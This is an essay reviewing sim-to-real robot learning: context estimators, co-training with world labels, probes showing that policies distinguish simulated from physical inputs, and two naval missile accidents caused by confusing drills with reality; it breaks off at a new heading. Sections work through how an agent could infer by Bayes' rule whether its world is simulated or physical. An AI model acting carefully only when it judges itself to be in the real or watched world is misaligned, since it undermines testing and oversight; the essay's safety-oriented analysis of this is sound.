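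They trained the estimator in three ways. In the first, it learned to output the simulator's true settings, as Yu, Tan, Liu and Turk had proposed in 2017 but tried only in simulation. In the second, another network predicted the next state from the current state, the action and *ĉ*, and the estimator learned to make those predictions accurate. In the third, the estimator learned to output whatever improved the policy's training objective. For comparison, they gave an "oracle" policy the true settings, which is possible only in simulation, and an "agnostic" policy only the current state.

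The first test was a simulated pendulum whose gravity, length and mass varied between 0.1 and 2 times their normal values. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. With all three settings varying, the agnostic policy averaged −575 and the oracle, which knew the true values, averaged −384. The best estimator of each of the three kinds averaged −420, −415 and −382, so the last did about as well as the oracle. Estimation helped much more when only the length varied (−181 for the best estimator, against −348 for the agnostic policy) than when only the mass varied (−163 against −175). Estimators that simply averaged over recent transitions often did badly. With only the mass varying, one of them scored −374, much worse than the agnostic policy's −175.

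In the second test, a robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The simulators varied the mass of the box and its friction with the tabletop and the tool. A harder version also moved the centre of mass by up to 4 cm, so that the box turned when the robot pushed it in the middle. Iannotta and colleagues trained each kind of policy three times. They then tested each trained policy 60 times on the physical robot, using three tabletop surfaces and four boxes with different fillings. The table gives average success rates.

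| Policy | Simulation | Physical robot | Simulation, centre of mass varied | Physical robot, centre of mass varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (true settings) | 97% | not possible | 95% | not possible |
| Agnostic (no estimate) | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Estimator trained on true settings | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Estimator trained to predict the next state | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Estimator trained on the policy's objective | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

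Apart from the oracle, the estimator trained to predict the next state did best or joint best in every column, and its advantage on the robot was larger in the harder version. In that version on the physical robot, policies with the other two estimators scored lower on average than the agnostic policy, on a measure that also counts speed and distance from the target, although the claim in the abstract is that policies with an estimator beat the agnostic policy "across all settings". One of the three policies trained with the third method never learned the task even in simulation, which lowered that method's average. The method's best run succeeded in 63% of physical attempts, more than any other policy.

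The weak results from learning the true settings are surprising, because it seems like the most direct method. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that a physical box differs from a simulated one in ways that no value of mass or friction can express. An estimator trained to predict motion might work better despite these differences. But each method had only three training runs, so the ranking could easily change.

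The agnostic policy had no memory, so the comparison also omits the strongest alternative, a policy with memory but no separate estimator, like the cube policy that inferred physical properties. Iannotta and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Their results support giving the policy some way to use its recent past more than they support this particular method.

Every policy that ran on the physical robot did 19 to 36 percentage points worse there than in simulation. A world label could not have narrowed that gap, because none of the training data came from the physical world.

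### One surprising contact

An agent could in principle use the same kind of inference to work out whether its world is physical. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 that it is. It closes its gripper on a cup, and the cup judders, slipping and catching several times before it settles. Let this happen in 30% of physical grasps but only 2% of simulated ones, because the simulator's friction rule is too simple to produce it often. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any others. Bayes' rule gives

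P(physical | judder) = (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.060 / 0.076 ≈ 0.79

A single contact has raised the probability of being in the physical world from 20% to 79%. The judder is 15 times as likely there as in the simulator, so it multiplies the odds by 15, from 1:4 to 15:4.

Smooth grasps are much weaker evidence in the other direction. They make up 98% of simulated grasps and 70% of physical ones, so each one multiplies the odds of a simulation by only 1.4. The agent needs to be 99.9% certain that it is in a simulation before risking damage a thousand times as large as the gain. Getting there from 80% would take 17 smooth grasps in a row, assuming each is independent evidence, which repeated grasps of the same cup wouldn't be.

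The agent also needs to know the two rates. It can learn the 2% from simulated training but not the 30%, because it has never grasped a physical cup. A developer would have to supply the 30% figure or add physical data to the training, which roboticists call co-training. Without either, the agent could at most notice that something rare had happened.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

The agent has to make its first grasp before it has felt anything. Akkaya and colleagues had the impression that their hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, though they didn't count the drops. They suspected that the policy's memory did not yet hold enough information about how the cube moved. Failures measured in simulation were also more common during the first few flips. In the pendulum tests, estimators that used 10 recent transitions mostly did slightly better than those that used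 30. Iannotta and colleagues think this is because a policy that needs 30 transitions has to act for longer on a poor estimate.

Chen and colleagues give an extreme counterexample in which the agent must choose one of *M* actions at the start. Only one action leads to a reward, and which one depends on the world. The agent can observe nothing beforehand that distinguishes the worlds, and it cannot undo its choice. With ten worlds, it chooses wrongly nine times out of ten, even with memory and further training, and then receives no reward for the rest of the episode, however long that lasts.

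Their guarantee excludes such cases because it requires a finite *D*, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. They argue that many robot tasks meet this requirement, since moving an arm to a new position or angle takes only a limited time. However, an arm that breaks a cup cannot return it to its unbroken state. The theorem therefore shows that a policy can learn what it needs from mistakes it can undo, but it does not cover physical damage.

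A partial answer is to give the policy a measure of its own uncertainty. Iannotta and colleagues cite Ilboudo, Kobayashi and Matsubara (2025), who represent the context as a distribution over possible physical settings, whereas most estimators output a single best guess. If a cube might weigh anything from 36 to 158 grams, a policy given a single estimate near the middle may grip a heavy cube too loosely. A policy given the whole range can grip firmly enough for the heaviest cube, then loosen its grip once it has sensed the weight. This works when a cautious first action exists, which is not the case in Chen's counterexample because every first action is final.

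### Friction does not reveal permanence

An agent with perfect estimates of mass, friction and delay still wouldn't know whether a broken finger stays broken, because two worlds can have the same values for all three even if an operator can reset only one of them. The cube policy lost 20 points, the value of four completed goals, whenever it dropped the cube, and this penalty was the same in every simulator. Its memory barely recorded the cube's mass, apparently because mass made little difference to the score. Whether the world was physical made no difference to the score, so nothing in training encouraged the policy to work it out.

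The researchers protected the real hand by strengthening parts that had broken before and by manually setting the maximum force of each motor, which they had found prevented breakages better than their automated methods. These measures worked regardless of what the policy had inferred.

A simulator can make damage last until the end of an episode. In one test, Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint of the simulated hand partway through an episode. The hand failed much more often at first, then less often as the policy adapted, though it never did as well as an intact hand. The policy could detect existing damage and work around it. But the test gave it no reason to protect its joints, because its actions hadn't caused the break and the next episode began with a new hand.

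Recent work on estimating physical settings doesn't show how a policy could infer whether damage is permanent. Iannotta's contexts contain at most four physical quantities, none of which concerns harm, and the policy's objective in the pushing task combines distance from the target with a fixed penalty for positions the arm cannot reach. Representing the estimate as a distribution doesn't help, because a distribution over mass and friction contains no information about permanence. A developer can instead penalise damage heavily in every simulator, so that the policy avoids damage everywhere and doesn't need to know whether it is in a simulator or the physical world. Runtime monitors, which track the robot's movement and can stop it, also work without that knowledge. Both approaches rely on decisions people made in advance, so the policy doesn't have to infer whether damage is permanent.

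### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose finally that a simulator is so good that every sequence of actions produces every sequence of sensor readings with the same probability as in the physical world. If *p* is the agent's initial probability that its world is physical and *L* is the probability of the readings it has received, which is now the same in both worlds, then Bayes' rule gives

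*pL* / (*pL* + (1 − *p*)*L*) = *p*

The agent's belief about which world it is in does not change. A longer memory, a larger network or a better designed experiment would not help, because each can only give the agent more readings that are equally probable in both worlds.

An agent doesn't need to tell the physical world apart from very similar ones to move well in it. Chen and colleagues point out that their limit on the agent's loss holds even when it can't. Roughly speaking, if two worlds respond in almost the same way, a policy that suits one will do almost as well in the other.

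Telling the controller which world it is in matters for preventing harm, because a simulated person and a real one may look the same to the robot's cameras, even after the robot hits them.

Aljalbout and colleagues think a perfect simulator is unattainable in practice, so some differences will remain for an agent to find. Randomised training can add more. Gravity in the cube simulators ranged evenly from 6 to 14 m/s², so only about 2.5% of them had a value within 0.1 of 9.8. An agent that could measure gravity that precisely, and knew its value on Earth, could treat a reading of 9.8 as evidence that its world was physical, because that reading would be about 40 times as likely there as in one of these simulators. A developer could remove this clue by fixing gravity at the right value. Any method of recognising simulations by their flaws becomes less reliable as developers correct those flaws,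 and they have good reason to, because a more accurate simulator also trains better movements. If an agent has to know which world it is in before it risks any harm, someone will eventually have to tell it.

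## Training with a label for the world

A world label becomes useful with co-training, in which the policy learns from both simulated and physical data. The data are usually demonstrations, which record what the robot sensed and what a person or a planning program made it do next, and the policy learns to imitate them. Somebody has to steer the robot through every physical demonstration, so a typical mixture contains a few dozen physical demonstrations and hundreds or thousands of simulated ones.

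Developers weight the two kinds of data so that the simulated ones don't swamp the rest. Let *L*<sub>r</sub>(*θ*) be the average imitation error on the physical data of a network with parameters *θ*, and *L*<sub>s</sub>(*θ*) its average error on the simulated data. Training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = *αL*<sub>r</sub>(*θ*) + (1 − *α*)*L*<sub>s</sub>(*θ*)

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of physical data. In practice, the software draws each training example from the physical set with probability *α*. Simply pooling 50 physical and 2,000 simulated demonstrations of equal length gives *α* ≈ 0.024. With *α* = 0.5, each physical demonstration would come up 40 times as often as each simulated one. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, and Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSim*, use *α* for the simulated share instead, so a value of 0.99 in their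 notation is 0.01 here.

### One image, two pushes

Suppose a camera image shows a box that has to move 10 cm. In the simulator the right push is 4 newtons (N), and on the physical table, which has more friction, it is 6 N. The rendering is so good that the two images are identical, and the policy has no label. If training minimises the squared error, the policy has to settle on the single force *f* that minimises

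*α*(*f* − 6)² + (1 − *α*)(*f* − 4)²

which is *f* = 6*α* + 4(1 − *α*). With *α* = 0.1 the policy pushes at 4.2 N and errs by 1.8 N on the robot. More data of the same kind won't help, because 4.2 N already is the best single answer for that mixture. Getting within 0.1 N of the right physical push would take an *α* of at least 0.95, which leaves the simulated data with hardly any influence.

Many recent policies are generative: they learn a probability distribution over actions and draw an action from it. The most common kind in co-training research is the diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a plausible action remains. Trained on the same mixture, a diffusion policy would avoid the compromise, but nine times out of ten it would draw the simulated push of about 4 N rather than the push of about 6 N.

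A label removes the conflict, because the image with (1, 0) and the image with (0, 1) are now different inputs. The best answers are 4 N and 6 N respectively, for any *α* strictly between 0 and 1. The simulated data still help, because the network uses the same layers to find the box in both cases. The network may learn a general rule, such as that physical boxes need 2 N more, and apply it to positions that only the simulated demonstrations cover. This isn't guaranteed, and with very few physical demonstrations the network may just memorise them.

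Real images usually differ from rendered ones, though. If the physical images have softer shadows, the agent can use them to tell which world it is in, and it is then unclear whether an explicit label adds anything.

### What co-training achieves without a label

Maddukuri's team used no label and still got large gains. They trained policies for six tasks, three on a robot arm in a kitchen and three on a humanoid at a table, with 50 or 20 physical demonstrations per task. Policies trained on the physical data alone succeeded in 45.3% of trials on average, and adding simulated data raised this to 83.2%. Part of the rise came from one task, closing a cabinet door, which went from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the averages are 52% and 80%.

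One of the humanoid's tasks, moving a cup from a plate to the table, had 20 physical and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. The best of several mixtures gave the physical data a share of *α* = 0.01, about half its share under simple pooling, and the humanoid succeeded 95% of the time. Cutting the physical share further, to 0.005 and then 0.001, brought success down to 60%.

In the box-pushing example, an unlabelled policy with *α* = 0.01 should push at 4.02 N, which is nearly the force that is right in simulation. So in the cup task, either the two worlds require nearly the same movement, or the network inferred from the images which world it was in. The first is plausible because gripping and carrying a cup depends much less on friction with the table than pushing a box does. The second is plausible because the humanoid's real camera had a fisheye distortion that the simulated one lacked, which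 could have made the two worlds easy to distinguish. Even so, success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70% when the simulated camera's viewpoint was not roughly matched to the real one.

Dong and colleagues used 35 physical demonstrations to train a humanoid to move an object from a deep bin to a neighbouring one. They trained two policies, a large pre-trained vision-language-action model called π<sub>0</sub> and a less capable policy called ACT, and ran 20 trials for each version.

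| Policy | Training data | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0</sub> | Simulated | 60% | 75% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | Physical | 70% | 70% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | Both | 75% | 95% |
| ACT | Simulated | 20% | 25% |
| ACT | Physical | 45% | 60% |
| ACT | Both | 65% | 80% |

The 95% and 80% figures count successes after retries. On the first attempt, the co-trained π<sub>0</sub> succeeded in one more trial than the version trained on physical data alone, so nearly all of its advantage came from second and third tries. Dong and colleagues attribute many of the failed first attempts to unstable grasps and minor collisions with the walls of the bin.

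Developers could easily tell a vision-language-action model that it is in simulation by adding the word "simulated" to its written instruction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which co-trains such models by reinforcement learning, instead uses the same instruction for a physical task and its simulated counterpart, so the model can tell them apart only by what it sees.

Unlabelled pooling doesn't always help much. *BIFROST* (2026) describes a low-cost arm whose motors had play, friction and flexibility that the simulator did not reproduce. On a physical pushing task, plain co-training was only marginally better than training on the physical data alone. This is roughly what one would expect from the box example when the physics gap is large.

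### Policies that learn to tell the worlds apart

The label experiment by Wei and colleagues used a task in which the physics gap is hard to avoid. A robot arm with one overhead camera and one wrist camera had to push the T-shaped block to a target pose. A person steered the arm to record the physical demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. Every physical test used the same 20 starting positions and a 90-second limit, and a trial counted as a success if a human operator would have left the block where it was. The team tested more than 40 policies in over 800 physical trials.

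Policies trained only on 10, 50 and 150 physical demonstrations succeeded in 2, 10 and 20 out of 20 trials, respectively. Adding 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations raised the best score to 14 with 10 physical demonstrations and to 19 with 50. The score with 150 was already perfect, so it could not rise. These are the best results from several values of *α*, so a fresh test would probably give somewhat lower scores, but selection alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 2 to 14. Performance fell sharply as *α* approached zero, so even a small amount of physical data made a big difference.

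These policies behaved differently in the two worlds even without a label. Wei and colleagues took one trained on 50 physical and 500 simulated demonstrations and found the training examples closest to each movement it made. On the physical robot, most of these examples came from the physical demonstrations, even though there were ten times as many simulated ones. The closest examples were simulated where the physical demonstrations had gaps. In the simulator, this pattern was reversed.

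The researchers used probes to test whether the networks represented the difference internally. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity alone, in this case whether the input was simulated or physical. The table gives the probes' accuracy for four policies.

| Physical demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | *α* | Accuracy after the vision layers | Accuracy at the final layer |
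|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0.75 | 100% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.75 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.75 | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 | 100% | 93% |

The perfect scores after the vision layers are unsurprising because the images differ between worlds. More interestingly, the information about the world survives to the final layer, even though each layer computes its output from the one before and so can lose that information but not recover it. Wei and colleagues infer that the networks had learned to use it in choosing actions. That doesn't quite follow, since a network can carry information without using it. A better test is to remove the clue to which world the policy is in and see whether the policy gets worse.

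They ran that test between two simulators. The second had more realistic physics and different lighting, and it stood in for the physical world. The policies trained on 2,000 demonstrations from the first simulator and 50 from the second, and each was tested in up to 200 trials in the second. When the researchers made the first simulator's images match the second's exactly but left the physics different, success fell slightly. Adding a one-hot label recovered the loss. When the physics matched, removing the visual difference improved success.

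This fits the box example well. Identical images do harm when they require different pushes, but a visual difference is only a distraction when the required push is the same. The relevant property is discernibility, which is how well one can tell simulated inputs from physical ones using the policy's internal representations.

The evidence is limited to one task, and Wei and colleagues never tried the label on the physical robot. The label also repaired only a small drop in performance. Matching the physics helped more, producing a policy that was 15.5% better, which suggests that developers who can improve the simulator's physics should do that first. The demonstrations came from a near-optimal planner in one world and a human in the other, so some of what the policies learned to distinguish may have been the demonstrators' styles.

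The researchers used the same pair of simulators to estimate the value of simulated data. Over the range tested, the mean squared error of the policy's actions was roughly proportional to *N*<sub>s</sub><sup>−0.285</sup> × *N*<sub>t</sub><sup>−0.587</sup>, where *N*<sub>s</sub> is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator and *N*<sub>t</sub> the number from the second. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations from the first simulator therefore reduced the error about as much as collecting three times as many from the second. Success rates eventually levelled off as the researchers added more demonstrations from the first simulator.

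### The case for making the worlds look alike

Other co-training methods try to make simulated and physical data indistinguishable to the network. Suppose the simulated demonstrations show the robot picking up mugs all over the table, but the physical ones cover only the left half. When the physical robot encounters a mug on the right, a network that represents simulated and physical images alike can immediately use the skill it learned in simulation, while one that represents them quite differently may not connect the mug with anything it learned there.

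*Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pursues this with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Each pair of a simulated example *i* and a physical example *j* has a mismatch score *C*<sub>ij</sub>, which grows with the distance between their internal representations and with the difference between the robot's poses. The method first finds the matching Π that minimises ΣΠ<sub>ij</sub>*C*<sub>ij</sub>, where Π<sub>ij</sub> is the weight it puts on the pair. Training then adjusts the network to lower this minimum while learning to imitate the demonstrations, so images taken with the arm in similar poses end up with similar representations. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 10 to 25 physical ones, many simulated examples have no true counterpart, so the method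 can leave them largely unmatched, at a penalty.

Cheng and colleagues tested the policies on a physical arm under conditions that the physical demonstrations had not covered, such as new starting positions, shapes and textures. Developers want simulated data for just these conditions, and their method improved results substantially. With camera images as input, it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 10% for plain co-training and 0% for physical data alone. With three-dimensional point clouds as input, the figures were 67%, 50% and 17%.

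These results are consistent with Wei's because the tasks differ in how much the right action depends on the world. Cheng and colleagues picked slow tasks in which the robot grips the object, they assume that the right action is largely the same in both worlds, and they say their method addresses only the visual gap. If the box needs 4 N in both worlds, a policy that confuses the two worlds can still apply the right force.

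Dong and colleagues claim more broadly that co-training itself pushes the network towards features that hold in both worlds. But their training only minimises the weighted loss, and they report no measurements of the network's representations. Wei probed networks trained with the same kind of loss and found that the difference between the worlds was still present at the last layer.

### Close together but still distinct

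Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, offer an account in which both schools are partly right. They derive the best possible diffusion policy for the weighted loss and find that it blends the physical and the simulated answer. If one leaves out the part that depends on the noisy action, the physical answer has the weight

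*ω* = *αk*<sub>r</sub> / (*αk*<sub>r</sub> + (1 − *α*)*k*<sub>s</sub>)

where *k*<sub>r</sub> measures how similar the current input's representation is to those of the physical training examples, and *k*<sub>s</sub> how similar it is to those of the simulated ones. In the box example, the blended push is 4 + 2*ω* newtons. Here is what it comes to on the physical robot with *α* = 0.1 and *k*<sub>r</sub> = 1.

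| Similarity to simulated examples (*k*<sub>s</sub>) | Weight of the physical answer (*ω*) | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4.2 N |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 5.1 N |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8 N |
| 0 | 1 | 6.0 N |

Complete separation looks best here only because the physical demonstrations cover this position. Where they don't, *k*<sub>r</sub> is close to zero and the policy can use only the simulated examples. If *k*<sub>s</sub> is also close to zero, it has no relevant examples to use. The simulated examples should be near enough to guide the policy where physical demonstrations are missing, but far enough away that physical demonstrations outweigh them where both are available.

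Lei and colleagues call representations disjoint if the two worlds form separate clusters, overlapping if the worlds coincide, and structurally aligned if they lie close together but remain distinct. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to map three numbers to two, using about 3,000 examples from a source domain and about 30 from a target domain that covered only part of the pattern. They also controlled the distance between the two sets of inputs. When the sets were far apart, the network more or less memorised the 30 target points. When they coincided, its outputs fell at random between the source and target answers. At a moderate distance, it reproduced the target pattern well, even where it had seen no target examples, and kept the target's shift instead of copying the source. Distance explained about half of the variation in error, and the proportion of source to target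 data explained about a fifth.

The robot experiments used three tasks (fitting a nut, putting away a mug and hanging up a mug), each with 50 target demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones. In two-dimensional plots the representations of the two worlds seemed to overlap, yet a simple probe told them apart nearly 100% of the time in every setting. Success was mostly higher when the representations were closer, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. The exception was a pair of simulators that differed in physics but looked much alike, where the correlation could be negative. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse with that pair than with a pair that differed in both physics and appearance. The pair that differed in both should be harder, but its images helped the policy choose its movements.

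Success also fell when Lei and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the network for making the worlds easier to distinguish. Average success in transfer between two simulators dropped from 0.52 to 0.47, with small declines on all three tasks. In another experiment, they tried to make the worlds harder to distinguish by adding a discriminator, a second network trained to identify the world from the policy's representation while the policy is trained to prevent it. A weak discriminator brought the representations of the worlds closer together but left them distinguishable. When the discriminator was strong enough to suppress the difference, greater similarity between the representations was associated with lower success.

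Their own method combines a label with a discriminator. The discriminator makes the main part of the representation similar in both worlds, and the label, attached separately, identifies the world. In the box example, the main part would amount to "10 cm short of the target", and the label would determine whether the force is 4 N or 6 N.

They tested this on a physical robot, with 30 trials for each task at each of three values of *α* (0.016, 0.1 and 0.3). Their published averages use the best value of *α* for each task. The last column below pools all 270 trials instead, because picking the best of three results inflates every method's average.

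| Training | Best *α* for each task | All three values of *α* |
|---|---|---|
| Physical data only | 28% | not applicable |
| Plain co-training | 51% | 39% |
| With optimal transport | 48% | 39% |
| With a discriminator | 48% | 38% |
| With a label | 51% | 40% |
| With a label and a discriminator | 62% | 52% |
| With a label, a discriminator and negative guidance | 70% | 54% |

The label alone made practically no difference on the physical robot. Wei's study did not include this test, and the result was worse than the simulator experiment had suggested. The most likely reason is that the camera images already showed which world the robot was in, so the label gave the network no new information. In Wei's experiment the label helped after the researchers had removed the visual difference between the worlds, and in Lei's it seems to have helped after a discriminator had suppressed that difference.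 The label would then be useful as a replacement for a missing clue rather than as a general improvement.

The combined method beat plain co-training by 13 to 16 points over all the trials, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The paper's text gives the method's success rate as about 74%, but the counts in its results work out to 70%. The comparison is less fair to optimal transport, because Lei and colleagues left out the step of Cheng's method that picks similar demonstrations to match.

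The last row involves guidance, a way of turning the label's influence up or down when the policy runs. During training the software hides the label in a fifth of the examples, so the network also learns an answer for when it has no label. The policy then combines its two answers:

*a* = (1 + *λ*)*a*<sub>label</sub> − *λa*<sub>no label</sub>

A diffusion policy applies this to its noise estimates at every step, but the effect is easier to see with finished forces. If the labelled answer is 6 N and the unlabelled one 4.2 N, *λ* = 0.5 gives 6.9 N, which exaggerates the difference between the worlds, and *λ* = −0.5 gives 5.1 N. Wei and colleagues found that *λ* = 0, which just uses the label, was better than plain co-training, but positive values were not. Lei and colleagues recommend −0.5, which would give the wrong force in the box example, where the labelled answer is exactly right. With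 only 50 physical demonstrations, though, the labelled answer is an unreliable estimate, and pulling it towards the average of both worlds may make it steadier. On the physical robot, negative guidance added six successes in 270 trials, too few to show whether it helps.

Two other methods from 2026 also combine separation with alignment. *World Translation* learns to convert simulated motion data into its physical equivalent. It can learn this conversion only after data from the two worlds form clearly separate groups in its representation, and the converted data then line up with the physical data. *BIFROST* aligns observations that lead to similar consequences, whether or not they look alike, and this worked better than plain co-training on its physical pushing task. Aligning by consequences may avoid the problems that aligning by appearance causes when the physics differs between worlds.

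### Using the data's origin only in training

Developers always know where their training data came from, and they can use that knowledge without giving the finished policy a label. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ambient Diffusion Policy* that a weighted mixture biases the policy even with the best weights, as it does in the box example. Their remedy depends on the order in which a diffusion policy builds an action. The policy settles the overall plan, such as which way to go round an obstacle, while there is still a lot of noise, and works out the fine details of the movement when little noise is left.

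The method therefore lets simulated data contribute only at noise levels where they agree with physical data. Take the pushes of 4 N and 6 N and add random noise with a typical size of 0.5 N. Somebody who saw only the noisy values could guess which world each came from about 98% of the time, if both were equally common. With noise of 10 N the guesses would be right only 54% of the time, so at that level a simulated push can stand in for a physical one almost without doing harm. At low noise, where the choice between 4 N and 6 N takes place, training leaves the simulated pushes out. (If two sources differ in their overall plan but share their fine movements, the method can use the weaker source at low noise instead.)

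In the team's experiments, this method handled the gap between simulation and reality, and other kinds of imperfect data, better than ordinary co-training did. The finished policy also has no label for the user to set, so nobody can set it wrongly. But the policy has only one behaviour, which is suited to the physical robot. If its developer tests it in the old simulator, it will push the simulated box at 6 N and overshoot.

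### A wrong label, and what a right one leaves out

If someone copies a configuration file from the simulator to the robot and forgets to change the label, the policy will push the physical box at 4 N instead of 6 N.

A false label may also have effects that are harder to predict. In training, the label always agreed with the images. If a robot's cameras show the physical world while its label reads "simulated", the network receives a combination that was absent from training, and nothing in the training determines whether it follows the label or the images. Wei's and Lei's studies report no run with a deliberately false label, though such a test would be easy to run. A policy trained with the label sometimes hidden can run without one when nobody is sure of the right setting, but in the box example it would then push at 4.2 N, hardly better than the 4 N it would use with the wrong label.

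Even a correct label carries no information about harm, because the loss measures only how far the network's movements are from the demonstrated ones. The label and the 6 N push are the same whether or not a wine glass stands behind the box.

A labelled policy could learn some caution indirectly. If the person who recorded the physical demonstrations slowed down near glasses and the simulated planner did not, the policy might learn to slow down near glasses when the label reads "physical". But it would be copying a habit, which might not extend to a hand on the table if no demonstration included one. The policy would also learn to be careless when the label reads "simulated", and it would then be careless on the physical robot if it were falsely given that label.

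A developer could also build the connection on purpose. In the simulator, the software would switch an extra input on and off at random and penalise broken objects only while it was on. The policy would learn to be careful when the input is on and quick when it is off. The input would then set how much damage the robot may risk, rather than report which world it is in. If a technician left the input off when running the physical robot, the robot would lose its caution, but the simulator's test results would not change.

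## Accidents caused by confusing simulation and reality

A technician who leaves a robot on its simulator setting makes a mistake that sailors have made with live missiles. In each of the accidents below, a simulated event, such as a mock attack, fed into real equipment, such as a launcher. The people or AI models involved mistakenly assumed either that everything was simulated or that everything was real.

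### Two missiles from USS Saratoga

On the night of 1 October 1992, the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga was taking part in a NATO exercise in the Aegean Sea. In a new phase starting at midnight, several allied ships would play the enemy, including the Turkish destroyer TCG Muavenet, about three miles away. According to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, which draws on the US Navy's court of inquiry, an officer in Saratoga's combat centre decided that evening to open the new phase with a mock missile attack on three of these ships. He didn't make sure that everyone taking part knew the attack was mock. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error* reports that the exercise rules required the missiles to stay in their canisters.

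The officers in the combat centre gave their orders to a target operator in the same room. He passed them on to two sailors at the launcher over a separate circuit that reached nobody else in the combat centre.

The launcher sailors slept at their workplace, and their supervisor woke them soon after 23:30. From what the supervisor said, one of them thought at first that it was an exercise. But they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night, a lieutenant on the phone sounded urgent, and jets were taking off from the deck. At 23:54 the target operator ordered them to "arm and tune" the missiles, which in their training meant real firing. When one of them asked, "Is this the real thing?", the target operator said it was.

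Nobody had briefed the target operator. An officer had told him to "take" the three ships, a term used in real combat, and nobody had said "exercise" or "simulated" to him. When he asked for permission to "arm and tune," the officers gave it without understanding what the phrase meant. He took their permission as confirmation that the attack was real.

The launcher crew fired two missiles shortly after 00:04. Seventeen seconds later the missiles hit Muavenet's bridge, killing five Turkish sailors, including the commanding officer, and seriously injuring 13 others. When the target operator reported the launch, the officers responded, "it's an exercise, it's all an exercise!"

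The officers believed that their orders would have no physical effect, while the launcher crew believed that the threat was real. Both errors were necessary for the accident. The crew would not have armed the missiles if they had also thought it was an exercise, and if the officers had also thought the attack was real, they would probably have asked why allied ships had turned hostile.

The sailor was right to ask whether it was real, but the only person he could ask, the target operator, knew no more than he did. The officers' orders sounded the same as orders in a real attack, so the operator would have said yes in either case, and the sailor learned nothing from his answer.

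An inspector had ranked Saratoga's combat centre first among the carriers he had inspected. But the ship had no checklist for exercises in which no weapons were to be fired, and no set procedure for checking the state of its weapons before them. No Navy school taught standard terms for real and simulated firing. Five years earlier, a jet from the same carrier had accidentally shot down a US Air Force plane that was playing an opponent.

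The Navy responded by ordering the removal of certain parts needed for firing, except on ships that had to defend themselves, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM* (1992). This safeguard did not depend on anyone understanding the situation. The missile system had gone 17 years without a similar accident.

### A Taiwanese console in combat mode

On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese navy corvette was in port in Kaohsiung, waiting for examiners to board for its annual evaluation. The Control Yuan's *彈劾案文*, an impeachment document from Taiwan's government watchdog, explains how the corvette launched an anti-ship missile at a fishing boat.

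The missiles could receive a launch order only through a removable connector. Safety rules posted at the console forbade the crew to fit connectors to live missiles during tests. The crew had two test sets, which let them check a missile's firing circuit while preventing the missile from launching. The console had a training mode, which simulated the launch procedure, and a combat mode, which the crew used both for live firing and for checking the circuit through a test set. After a restart, the console returned to the mode it was last in.

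That morning, the crew attached the test sets at missile positions 1 and 2. The chief petty officer in charge of fire control, Chen Ming-hsiu, then ordered a connector attached at each of the four positions, including the two with live missiles. When the console's display developed a fault, he had a sailor remove the connectors. A petty officer, Kao Chia-chun, found them in the radar room and put all four back.

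Once the display worked, Chen checked the circuits in combat mode. He told Kao to enter two imaginary targets and keep the system ready for the examiners, then left for five to seven minutes to report the repair and get a drink of water. While Chen was away, Kao practised the launch procedure alone. The screen showed missiles 3 and 4 as live, and missile 3 as ready to fire. Missile 3 launched at 8:15.

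Kao pressed the cancel button, but the missile had already launched. According to Liberty Times Net's coverage of the later trial, it flew for about two minutes and searched for a target automatically. It went through a fishing boat 40 nautical miles off the Penghu islands, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring the three others aboard. The court sentenced Kao, Chen and the ship's weapons officer to between 14 months and two years in prison.

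The court said Chen failed to notice that the console was in combat mode, but the watchdog said he had set it to that mode himself. Both could be true if he chose combat mode for the circuit test and then forgot about it. Combat mode was appropriate for that test but became dangerous when Kao began to practise.

For the type of attack Kao had chosen, the console automatically selected missiles 1 and 3, so he sent a launch order to both. The test set stopped one of them, according to the Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016). The other had no test set, and it launched and killed a man. This comes close to a controlled experiment, because Kao had the same false belief about both missiles and the console was in the same mode for both.

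According to the Control Yuan's *調查報告* (investigation report), the belief that the test should use live missiles went back several years. The examiners' scoring sheet had once specified a test set and training mode, but a revision removed those words. Chen thought only a live missile with its connector fitted would show that the whole system was ready. Of the 12 ships in the fleet, his and one other had drawn four or five connectors for these inspections since 2014, and the examiners had never objected. Each inspection that ended without a launch must have made the practice look safer than it was.

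Other protections were missing. The rules required two people for the tests, and an officer or supervisor had to be present if the crew connected a live missile. Nearly six years after the missile entered service on this class of ship, the navy still had no drill manual for it. Kao had slept for about four hours. The missile had no self-destruct mechanism because the navy installed one only for formal exercises, and the defence ministry said the day's event was a "test of training results", not an exercise (*MND denies conspiracy theories regarding Navy missile fiasco*). The navy promised to redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches (Taipei Times, 2016).

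### Simulated attacks that set off real alarms

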